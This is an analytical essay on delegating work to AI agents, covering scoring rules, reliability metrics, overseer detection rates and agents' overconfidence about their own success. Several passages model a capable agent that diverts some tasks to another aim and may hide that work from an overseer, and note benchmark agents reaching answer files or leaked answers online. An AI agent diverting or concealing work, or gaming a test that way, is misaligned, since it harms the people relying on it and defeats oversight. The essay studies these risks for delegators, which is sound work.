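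The paper's scoring rule can favour the worse choice because it penalises missed opportunities twice. The score is the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones, and the lowest score wins. A missed opportunity counts as a loss and also fails to count as a gain. An agent that takes half of the opportunities it comes across, each worth 10, earns 5 on average but scores 0. A delegator with a sure payoff of 1 scores −1, so it appears better. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem.

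One of the worked examples also fails. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, or leave it shut. For 50 dollars, Bob, who is more risk-averse, will learn one value that isn't in the box and then decide for her. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should pay him. But opening the box is worthwhile on average only if Bob learns that it doesn't contain −400, so what he learns is worth at most about 29 dollars, even to someone with exactly Alice's aims. She should therefore keep her money and leave the box shut. The general argument about reach doesn't depend on this example.

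### How much harm the stronger agent may do

Suppose an aligned agent solves 60% of its tasks, each worth 100, and does no harm on the rest. Its average value is 60 per task. A stronger agent acts on 90% of the tasks. It solves four-fifths of those, but in the other fifth it pursues some other aim, which does harm *x*. Its average value per task is 0.72 × 100 − 0.18*x*, which is more than 60 only if *x* is below about 67.

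A delegator that counted finished tasks would compare 90 with 60 and choose the stronger agent whatever *x* was. The break-even harm depends heavily on how often the agent diverts its work:

| Share of the stronger agent's work that is diverted | Break-even harm per diverted task |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 567 |
| 10% | 233 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 30% | 11 |
| one third | 0 |

An overseer that catches half of the diverted work and rejects nothing else would double these figures. However, diverted work may be harder to catch than an honest mistake, particularly if the agent is trying to hide it.

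The table treats *x* as fixed, but harm may grow with capability. An agent that can act on 90% of tasks probably has wider permissions than one that can act on 60%, so it can also do more damage. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a similar effect when an AI is given more information. In its example, 40% of patients need a treatment, and each correct treatment is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. Without advice, the doctor does best by treating nobody, for a payoff of 0. If the doctor gives an AI one more fact about each patient, the AI could use it to pick out exactly the right people, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead get the wrong 60% treated without contradicting anything the doctor knows, for a payoff of −0.6. Considering just these two extremes, the AI is worth consulting only if the good one is more than 60% likely.

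Their remedy is to limit how much the AI can influence. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The shop could do the same by letting an unfamiliar agent edit only the help pages. Such limits reduce the good an agent can do as well as the harm.

The share of diverted work is also hard to measure. If the delegator audits 50 of the stronger agent's finished tasks and finds 5 diverted, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 22%. The break-even harm could then be anywhere from about 50 to 900. These ranges also assume that the auditor recognises every diversion and can tell it from an honest mistake.

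Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was far easier to estimate than capability in their simulations. But their estimator received the payoffs of both principals and agents for every outcome it observed. That information makes it easy to compare preferences, but judging capability also requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved. A delegator working with language models doesn't have the agents' payoffs, so I expect alignment to be harder to estimate than capability in practice.

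The agent with the better average can still cause a rare, very large loss. The stronger agent diverts about 180 of every 1,000 tasks. If 179 of those do no harm and one costs 9,000, the average harm per diverted task is 50, and the stronger agent earns more per task, 63 against 60. But that one loss equals the aligned agent's earnings from 150 tasks, and a small shop might not survive it. A delegator that vulnerable should limit the possible loss before comparing averages.

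An alternative to averaging is to plan for the worst kind of agent one might have. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) looks for the rules that give a principal the best result when the agent has the worst preferences it might have. Under these rules, which include quotas, budgets and rankings, every type of agent he considers behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. For example, the shop might tell an agent to approve exactly 20 of each day's 100 refund claims. An agent that is too generous to everyone can then no longer approve too many, and has reason to pick the 20 most deserving. The quota wouldn't help against an agent that favours particular customers.

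### The ally principle

A delegator that can't estimate *x* might prefer the simpler rule of picking the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. Political scientists call this the *ally principle* and have studied it mainly in legislatures that delegate to government agencies.

Under the ally principle, a principal delegates to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) reviews the standard models, including the one in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004). The principle holds when the candidates differ only in their preferences, but it can fail when they differ in capacity or are not fully informed. It therefore isn't enough to decide between a more capable agent and a better-aligned one, though it works as a tie-breaker between agents of similar capability.

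Evidence from real legislatures is mixed. Some of the studies Jo reviews find less delegation when different parties control the legislature and the executive, as the principle suggests, but one finds no link. These tests are indirect because nobody has a good measure of what an agency wants. A delegator has much the same difficulty with an AI agent.

In Jo's own model, the principle can also fail when the delegatee has a subordinate. Suppose the shop wants product descriptions of 100 words, and an orchestrator passes the job to a subagent that prefers 200. Rewriting takes effort, so the orchestrator rewrites only drafts that are more than 20 words off its own target. A subagent that knows this will hand in a draft 20 words over the orchestrator's target. An orchestrator that shares the shop's target then delivers 120 words, while one that prefers 80 delivers the 100 the shop wanted. If the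 subagent doesn't anticipate the limit and hands in 200 words, the orchestrator rewrites the text to its own target, and the shop is again better off with the orchestrator that shares its target.

Outside pressure can also be a reason to choose an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models an agency that sets rules, which an industry then lobbies to weaken. If the legislature wants regulation of strength 10 and lobbying will reduce it by 3, it should choose an agency that wants 13. By the same reasoning, a shop whose purchasing agent tends to concede to persuasive sellers might want an agent that is stingier than the owner.

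Repeated dealings can also change which agent to choose. *Embracing the Enemy* (Delgado-Vega and Schneider, 2024) models a principal that can influence, but not fully control, which of two agents takes charge. In a single round, it should back the agent whose preferences are closer to its own. Over many rounds, once the more distant agent has been in charge, the principal does better to keep backing that agent in return for more moderate decisions. This arrangement depends on the agent caring about being in charge later, so a delegator can't use it with a subagent that has no memory of the last task and no stake in the next.

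## Measuring capability and reliability for each role

The calculations so far have assumed that success rates and detection rates are known. In practice, a delegator has to estimate them from tests, and an average test score leaves out much of the information the delegator needs.

Suppose a steady agent always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of passing any task each time it runs. Both average 80%. But if the delegator picks a task at random and runs it five times, the steady agent has an 80% chance of passing all five runs, and the erratic agent has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance.

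Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. The steady agent scores 80% on both, while the erratic agent's pass@5 is above 99.9%. Pass^k is the better measure when every result goes straight to a customer, and pass@k is better when a good test suite can pick out a correct attempt.

Running each of 100 tasks twice can distinguish the two agents, because the steady agent would get the same result both times on all 100 tasks and the erratic agent on only about 68. Running each task once can't, since both agents would pass about 80.

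### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues turn their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher being better:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
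| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or parameter names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
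| | Brier score | Both of these together, from the squared error of the confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that pass. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all pass or all fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two.

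The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent's true *p* is 0.8 on every task, so it should score 0.36, but over five runs it would average 0.49. An agent whose outcomes were all coin flips should score 0 but would average 0.2. A few runs often agree by luck, so the metric makes agents look more consistent than they are. With *K* runs per task, a delegator can remove this bias by replacing the score C with (K·C − 1)/(K − 1).

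The preprint's version of the formula estimated the variance differently and, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers reported the mistake. The faulty score still has a practical meaning, because it is the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. The older scores in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* range from 0.31 to 0.77 on 26 tasks, which would mean that the least consistent agent had the same outcome in all five runs on 8 tasks, and the most consistent on 20.

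Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that passes 80% of tasks normally and 68% after rewording scores 0.85. This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it would normally pass and pass ten it would normally fail, the score is 1, even though the wording changed the outcome of 20 tasks.

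Resource consistency is e^(−x), where x is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean for each resource, averaged across resources. Scores on the tracker run from 0.68 to 0.81, so the standard deviation is very roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. A delegator with a fixed budget per task should allow for this variation.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging it in would hide rare catastrophes.

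### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing, reading files and running code. They used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and changes the airline's database. Each model did every task five times under normal conditions. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the data formats.

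The tracker's results for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents look like this:

| | Least accurate | Most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is nearly five times as high, while consistency and robustness each differ by only 0.05. About four fifths of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, which the Brier score alone determines.

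The Brier score rises with accuracy even when an agent learns nothing about its own limits. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 if it passed 16.7% of them and 0.83 if it passed 80%. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they designed the metrics so that gains in accuracy don't automatically produce gains in reliability, but the Brier score doesn't have that property.

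Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with overall reliability, so a delegator who knows an agent's accuracy learns little more from its overall reliability score. Accuracy's correlation with consistency is only about 0.54. The case for measuring reliability separately therefore depends on the individual metrics, which support the claim that reliability has lagged behind capability.

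For example, two agents on the tracker have nearly the same accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%. The first scores 0.96 for prompt robustness and 0.55 for outcome consistency, while the second scores 0.76 and 0.73. A delegator whose briefs vary in wording might prefer the first agent, and one that sends the same brief every night might prefer the second.

An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. This is why the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. Most agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

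### Objections to the metrics

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do, that they tried only one scaffold (the software around the model) per benchmark, and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could. Agents that work best at a higher setting may be less consistent than these results suggest.

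An open review of the preprint on PREreview criticises the equal weights in the overall score, because a financial firm should care more about harm than about varying costs. The reviewer also points out that nobody had tested whether the twelve metrics overlap. The predictability scores rely on the agents' own reports of their confidence, and a language model judges the harm.

That judge is instructed to rate exposed personal data between 6 and 8 out of 10, which its instructions call "high" severity. The paper's metric counts scores in that range as medium and gives them half the maximum weight, so harm scores come out lower than they would under the judge's own labels.

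The test of tool failures may be too easy as well. In the published pseudocode, 20% of calls initially fail, but the software retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures, which may partly explain why most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness.

### Predicting success on a particular task

A delegator usually wants to know how an agent will do on the task at hand, which may be easier or harder than the tasks in a benchmark. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty *b* with probability

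P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where *s* says how steeply the chance of success changes around the point where ability equals difficulty. At that point it is 50%.

Suppose one agent passes 70% of a set of easy tasks with difficulty −1, and another passes 55% of a set of hard tasks with difficulty 1. With s = 1, their abilities are about −0.15 and 1.20. On a task of difficulty 0, their predicted success rates are 46% and 77%, so the second agent is a much better choice despite its lower raw score.

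Fitting the model requires results from many agents on overlapping tasks. A delegator also has no record from which to estimate a new task's difficulty. A single ability score can't describe an agent like the earlier one that succeeded only at single-file changes.

An *ability profile* deals with some of this. People or a language model rate each test task on several demands, such as how much specialist knowledge it takes, how many steps depend on each other and how much of the brief is ambiguous. The agent's test results show what level of each demand it can handle. The shop could rate a new task before anyone attempts it and compare the ratings with the available agents' profiles to predict which ones can do it. The prediction will be less accurate if the list leaves out an important demand. If the difficulty lies in a badly documented payment system and no scale covers documentation, every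 agent will look better suited than it is.

An agent that does well at a few tasks in a subject area may still do badly at others there, so a few good results don't justify skipping these measurements. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested this on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. In each task, the model predicted one column of a table, such as a social survey, from the other columns. For GPT-4o mini, which dataset a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in performance. In many datasets, the model predicted one column very well and another worse than chance.

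When they divided each score by that of a model trained on the correct answers, to adjust for how predictable each column was, the dataset explained 53% of the variation in scores. So the language model was stronger in some subjects than others, but this was largely obscured in the raw scores. These were older models making predictions from tables, and the results might differ for an agent's tasks. Still, a delegator should test a model on the kind of task it plans to hand over, not just on the subject. Asking the model how well it would do was a comparatively poor substitute for testing it.

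### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. The curve has the form used in item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

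If *h* is the 50% horizon, the longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate *r* is

t = h · ((1 − r)/r)^(1/s)

The steepness *s* makes an enormous difference. Here are two invented agents with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Required success rate | Steeper curve, s = 1 | Flatter curve, s = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 33 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 10 minutes |
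| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 20 seconds |

A delegator that hands four-hour tasks to an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should expect half of them to fail. If it needs 80% success, it has to keep to tasks about a seventh to a quarter as long. The 50% horizon may be useful as it stands when there is a good overseer and failed tasks are easy to retry, but it is far too long a limit for unchecked work.

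The 99% row is weak evidence because it depends on the shape of the curve at its far end, where failures are rare and a few faulty tasks can distort it. If 2% of the short tasks have wrong answer keys, even a perfect agent would score only 98% on them. Tasks of the same length also make different demands, and a horizon measured for an agent working alone doesn't directly measure how well it delegates or checks.

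### Testing one role at a time

The planner and executor pairings showed that an executor's score depends heavily on which agent wrote the plan. A test of one role therefore has to keep the agents in the other roles fixed, or it will measure the performance of the whole team.

*SwarmBench* does this for orchestrators. Each of the ten models tested as an orchestrator chooses from the same set of subagent models, with a written description of each. The orchestrator may not use tools or answer a task itself, and part of the context is hidden from it, so that it can't make up for poor delegation by doing the work alone. The 400 samples cover eight kinds of task. Three kinds, such as a large batch of downloads, mainly require splitting the work. Another three, such as tracing a fault through logs and metrics, depend on giving subagents the right roles. The last two, writing a long survey article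 and filling a table from web searches, depend on combining the subagents' results.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.5, and led on six of the eight tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B had nearly equal averages, 40.4 and 40.6, but DeepSeek led by 12 points on downloads and Qwen by 8 on mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 working alone, but it did worse as an orchestrator on the download task, so neither score is a substitute for the other.

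The tasks differ too much in difficulty for the raw scores to show which part of orchestration is weakest. The best score for tracing faults was 10 out of 100, whereas every model scored above 50 for reviewing papers from several perspectives. So a language model also rated each orchestrator separately on splitting, delegating and combining. The ratings for combining were consistently the lowest, and the weaker models did especially badly at it.

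This could be partly unfair to the combining step, which comes last, because an orchestrator that has split a task badly may receive reports that nobody could turn into a good answer. A cleaner test would give every orchestrator the same set of reports, including two that contradict each other, and compare how well they combine them. A delegator can build such a test from old work with little effort. The test would also measure how often the orchestrator accepts a wrong report, which a rating for "combining" doesn't.

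Evaluating an overseer requires measuring both its detection rate and its false rejection rate. Its overall accuracy is misleading. If the delegatee is right 80% of the time, an overseer that approves everything gives the right verdict 80% of the time without catching any errors.

The two rates also come from different samples. Suppose the shop gives its overseer 100 finished changes, of which 80 are correct and 20 wrong. It rejects 16 of the wrong ones and 4 of the correct ones:

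| | Observed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 16 of 20, or 80% | 58% to 92% |
| False rejection rate | 4 of 80, or 5% | 2% to 12% |

A better delegatee makes fewer errors to test the overseer on. If the delegatee is right 98% of the time, the shop would need about 1,000 changes to get 20 wrong ones. It can plant errors instead, but these may be easier to find than real ones. Somebody other than the overseer also has to establish which results were wrong, because the overseer records the errors it misses as correct work.

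### How many trials are enough

The number of trials a delegator needs depends on the decision. In the shop example with the better overseer, delegating was worthwhile if the delegatee succeeded at least 65% of the time. If the delegatee passes 32 of 40 trial tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 65% to 90%, which is just enough to justify delegating. The interval for the overseer's detection rate is also wide, but all of it lies above the 40% at which checked delegation broke even.

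Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives an upper bound of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. After 30 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 10%. Showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 clean trials, or about 475 trials in total if one fails.

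A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their post that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it no longer mattered how it failed. By the rule of three, supporting the lower figure would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting the upper one would take about 300,000. Few delegators can run that many tests, so a good overseer or a limit on the damage the agent can do will often be a more practical form of assurance.

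All of these figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one task may not be independent. Five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs. For the erratic agent, all 130 are independent evidence, so the standard error of its 80% success rate is 3.5 points. For the steady agent, the second to fifth runs add no information, so the standard error is 7.8 points, the same as with one run per task. To learn how an agent does on new work, a delegator should therefore add tasks. More runs per task help show how much the agent's results vary when it repeats a task.

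Small differences between models need the same caution. In *SwarmBench*, the small Qwen3-30B beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an orchestrator on mathematics by 69 to 60, although it had the lowest average of the ten models. With about 50 problems, the confidence interval for that difference would extend nearly 20 points to either side, so the result is weak evidence that Qwen3-30B is better even at orchestrating mathematics.

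### What spoils an estimate

A benchmark score is inflated if the agent can find the answers. Princeton University fixed three ways this could happen in its GAIA tests: agents could reach a file containing the correct answer, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to copies of the answers online. A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions in training, which is harder to detect. Private tasks from the delegator's past work avoid most of these problems if the agent can't look up the original solutions.

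Mistakes in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. A missing software component made the GAIA agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench set. When Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out, accuracy rose and the agents looked better calibrated, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. It is worth reading a few of an agent's failures before concluding that it can't do something.

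Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. If the model, prompt, tools or workflow change, that evidence may no longer apply, and whoever relies on it should retest the affected parts.

Rabanser and colleagues are more doubtful that this traditional approach can yet work for AI agents, since a general agent may encounter any website or instruction and there is no agreed definition of failure. A delegator often has an easier task, because it can define the conditions and failures for its own work. For the shop, the conditions might be single-file changes to one program with a fixed set of tools, and a failure might be any change that breaks a test or touches the price logic. The shop can then count failures per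 hundred such changes without defining reliability for agents in general.

Retesting an agent after every update takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, a delegator needs about 200 tasks for the old version and another 200 for the new one. It can use fewer tasks by choosing ones near the limit of the agent's ability. In item response theory, a task that the agent passes half the time gives about five times as much information about a small change in ability as one that it passes 95% of the time. But an update can also break something the agent used to do easily, such as leaving the price logic alone, so easy tasks where a failure would do serious harm belong in the retest too.

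## How well agents predict their own success

Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed at a given task takes only one more prompt, which is much less work than testing it on hundreds of tasks. But agents usually overestimate their chances.

Agents in all three roles make decisions that depend on how likely they think they are to succeed. A delegator has to judge whether its chance of success is high enough to keep a task. A delegatee has to decide whether to accept or refuse a task. An overseer that is unsure of its verdict can give it anyway or pass the work to a stronger agent or a human.

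DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for an agent that can either act or escalate to a human. If escalating costs *c* and an error costs *L*, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a question from the shop's overseer takes 30 dollars' worth of the owner's time and a wrong verdict costs 300 dollars, the overseer should ask whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right. If it overestimates its chances by 15 points, it will ask only when its true chance is below 75%. On a verdict with a true chance of 80%, it will go ahead and lose 60 dollars on average, when asking would have cost 30.

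### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two delegatees each get 60 of 100 changes right. The first states 60% confidence on every change. The second states 95% on the 60 changes it will get right and 85% on the 40 it will get wrong.

The first agent is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, while the second discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since its average confidence is 91%. If a delegator needs a 65% chance of success and takes both agents' estimates at face value, it will give all the work to the second. Once it knows the second agent's record, it can hand over only the changes rated 95% and get 60 correct results, whereas the first agent's record would never help it choose between changes.

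The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The first agent scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 1. *Expected calibration error* groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. It is 0 for the first agent and 0.37 for the second.

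### Estimates before the work begins

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. A model that can reason first might do better.

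Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared two small models, with about nine billion parameters each, with the frontier model GLM-5.2. Each model read the description of a command-line task and estimated its chance of success before doing anything. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the harder of the two benchmarks:

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBLite, actual success | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
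| TBLite, overestimate | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual success | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, overestimate | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

Adding the rows together gives each model's predicted success rate. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 predicted about 86% and Qwen3.5-9B about 80%, a 6-point difference, although their actual success rates differed by 31 points. Qwen3.5-9B also predicted more success than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks, although its actual success rate was 10 to 13 points lower. A delegator that chose between these two small models based on their predictions would have picked the weaker one.

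On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

On TBLite, even GLM-5.2's estimates were less accurate than if it had stated its own average success rate for every task. Its Brier score, given here in the usual form where lower is better, was 0.21, compared with about 0.20 for that constant estimate. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, compared with about 0.25 for the constant estimate. The comparison includes only one frontier model, so it is weak evidence about frontier models in general.

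### Estimates during and after the work

In tests by Barkan and colleagues, working on a task did not consistently improve agents' estimates of whether they would succeed. The researchers gave ten models 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submission than at the first step.

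The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first made them better at telling those tasks from the ones they would fail. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly, but by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimate whether the work would succeed. It did so at three stages for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Before the work, it could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, as an overseer would. In a variant of the review, it had instructions to look for bugs before estimating.

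| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after a normal review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a normal review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
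| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its reviewers predicted 77%. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than a normal review did, even though the reviewer had more information. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this difference may be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent that had read only the code estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to find. The reviewer thought the patch looked sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

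The estimates mostly fell during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. They fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so a delegator that stopped a run when confidence dropped would have stopped both kinds. The Sonnet models' confidence, by contrast, rose. The reason may be that Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer looking at unfinished work, but the models and tasks also differed.

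Looking for bugs reduced the overestimates by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents. In one case, a one-line change to a library website failed after the normal reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance.

Part of this improvement comes simply from lower confidence overall. When most patches fail, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration but doesn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the bug hunt added no useful information. With Claude it fell by 8 and 16, and with Gemini by 5 and 18. Those two reviewers may have been finding real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

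More recent models have much the same problem, with one exception. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents predict their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, and their predictions correlated little with their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. A delegator therefore can't correct every agent's estimate by subtracting the same amount.

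### From estimates to decisions

Accurate estimates are useful only if agents act on them. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar for a correct solution and losing a dollar for a wrong one. Half the tasks were ones every model had solved and half were ones every model had failed, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average.

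The models mostly accepted contracts when their stated confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues conclude that these decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates, and that the losses came from the estimates being too high. This is a lenient test, because almost any threshold is rational under some attitude to risk. The models were told to maximize profit, which calls for a threshold of 50%, but they used higher ones. This caution partly made up for their overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts, the right number, even though its stated confidence stayed too high.

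Models also differ a lot in how cautious they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was and measured how high that accuracy had to be before each model acted on the prediction more often than it escalated. This threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which usually escalated however accurate the prediction was. Model size did not explain the differences. No threshold was wrong, because the prompt did not say how bad an error was compared with escalating. When the prompt said an error was four times as bad, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had both this information and extended thinking. A delegator should therefore state in the brief how bad an error is compared with escalating, and leave the agent room to reason about it.

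A statement of confidence or doubt can by itself change whether a model asks for help. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let models reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of the reasoning. The model then either answered or called a tool for help. Across pairings of nine open-weight models with two sets of questions, the rate of tool calls was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

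These changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. Only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning the model switched to seeking help on a question it got wrong alone or to answering one it got right. If the changes had fallen on random questions, the share of appropriate ones would have been only 2 percentage points lower. Without any inserted sentence, most models sought help more often on the questions they would fail, but only by about 6 percentage points.

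The experiment shows that a model may not correct a false statement about its confidence, so a change in how often an agent delegates is weak evidence that it has learned its limits. The sentence given to the models was uninformative, so its badly targeted effects are unsurprising, and models might still respond well to an accurate estimate. The experiment also used short questions, not long agentic tasks.

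### Recalibrating on past outcomes

The simplest remedy is to correct an agent's estimates using its record. *Platt scaling* replaces a stated confidence *c* with

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a · ln(c/(1 − c)) + b)))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit past outcomes. If *a* is positive, a task with a higher stated confidence keeps a higher corrected one, and the AUROC does not change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports positive values for all 22 pairs of model and task it covers. Recalibration of this kind fixes the level of the estimates but can't make an agent better at telling tasks apart.

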